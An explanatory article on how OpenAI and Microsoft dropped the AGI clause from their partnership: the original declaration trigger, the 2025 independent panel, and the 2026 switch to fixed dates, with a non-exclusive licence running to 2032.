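Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. For several years, a great deal of money therefore depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), the companies' agreement used the Charter's definition of AGI.

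Under the original arrangement, Microsoft could lose some of those rights if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by making the declaration. In October 2025, the companies reduced this conflict of interest by requiring an independent panel to confirm any declaration. Microsoft also secured important rights until 2032, so less depended on whether AGI was declared. But the experts on the panel would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant before they could judge whether a system outperformed humans at it.

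In April 2026 the companies removed the clause. Exame reports that there is no longer a panel, and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce whether it has reached AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however far the technology advances, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will also pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a limit.

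The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through Amazon. But a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Calendar dates, such as the start of 2032, gave Microsoft that certainty because both sides can agree on when they arrive.

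Brockman's statement in September that "we're there" had no effect on Microsoft's licence. The term "AGI" may still matter in other contracts. According to Reporter.gr, OpenAI also put a clause about AGI in its investment agreement with Amazon, which was not a party to the April deal.
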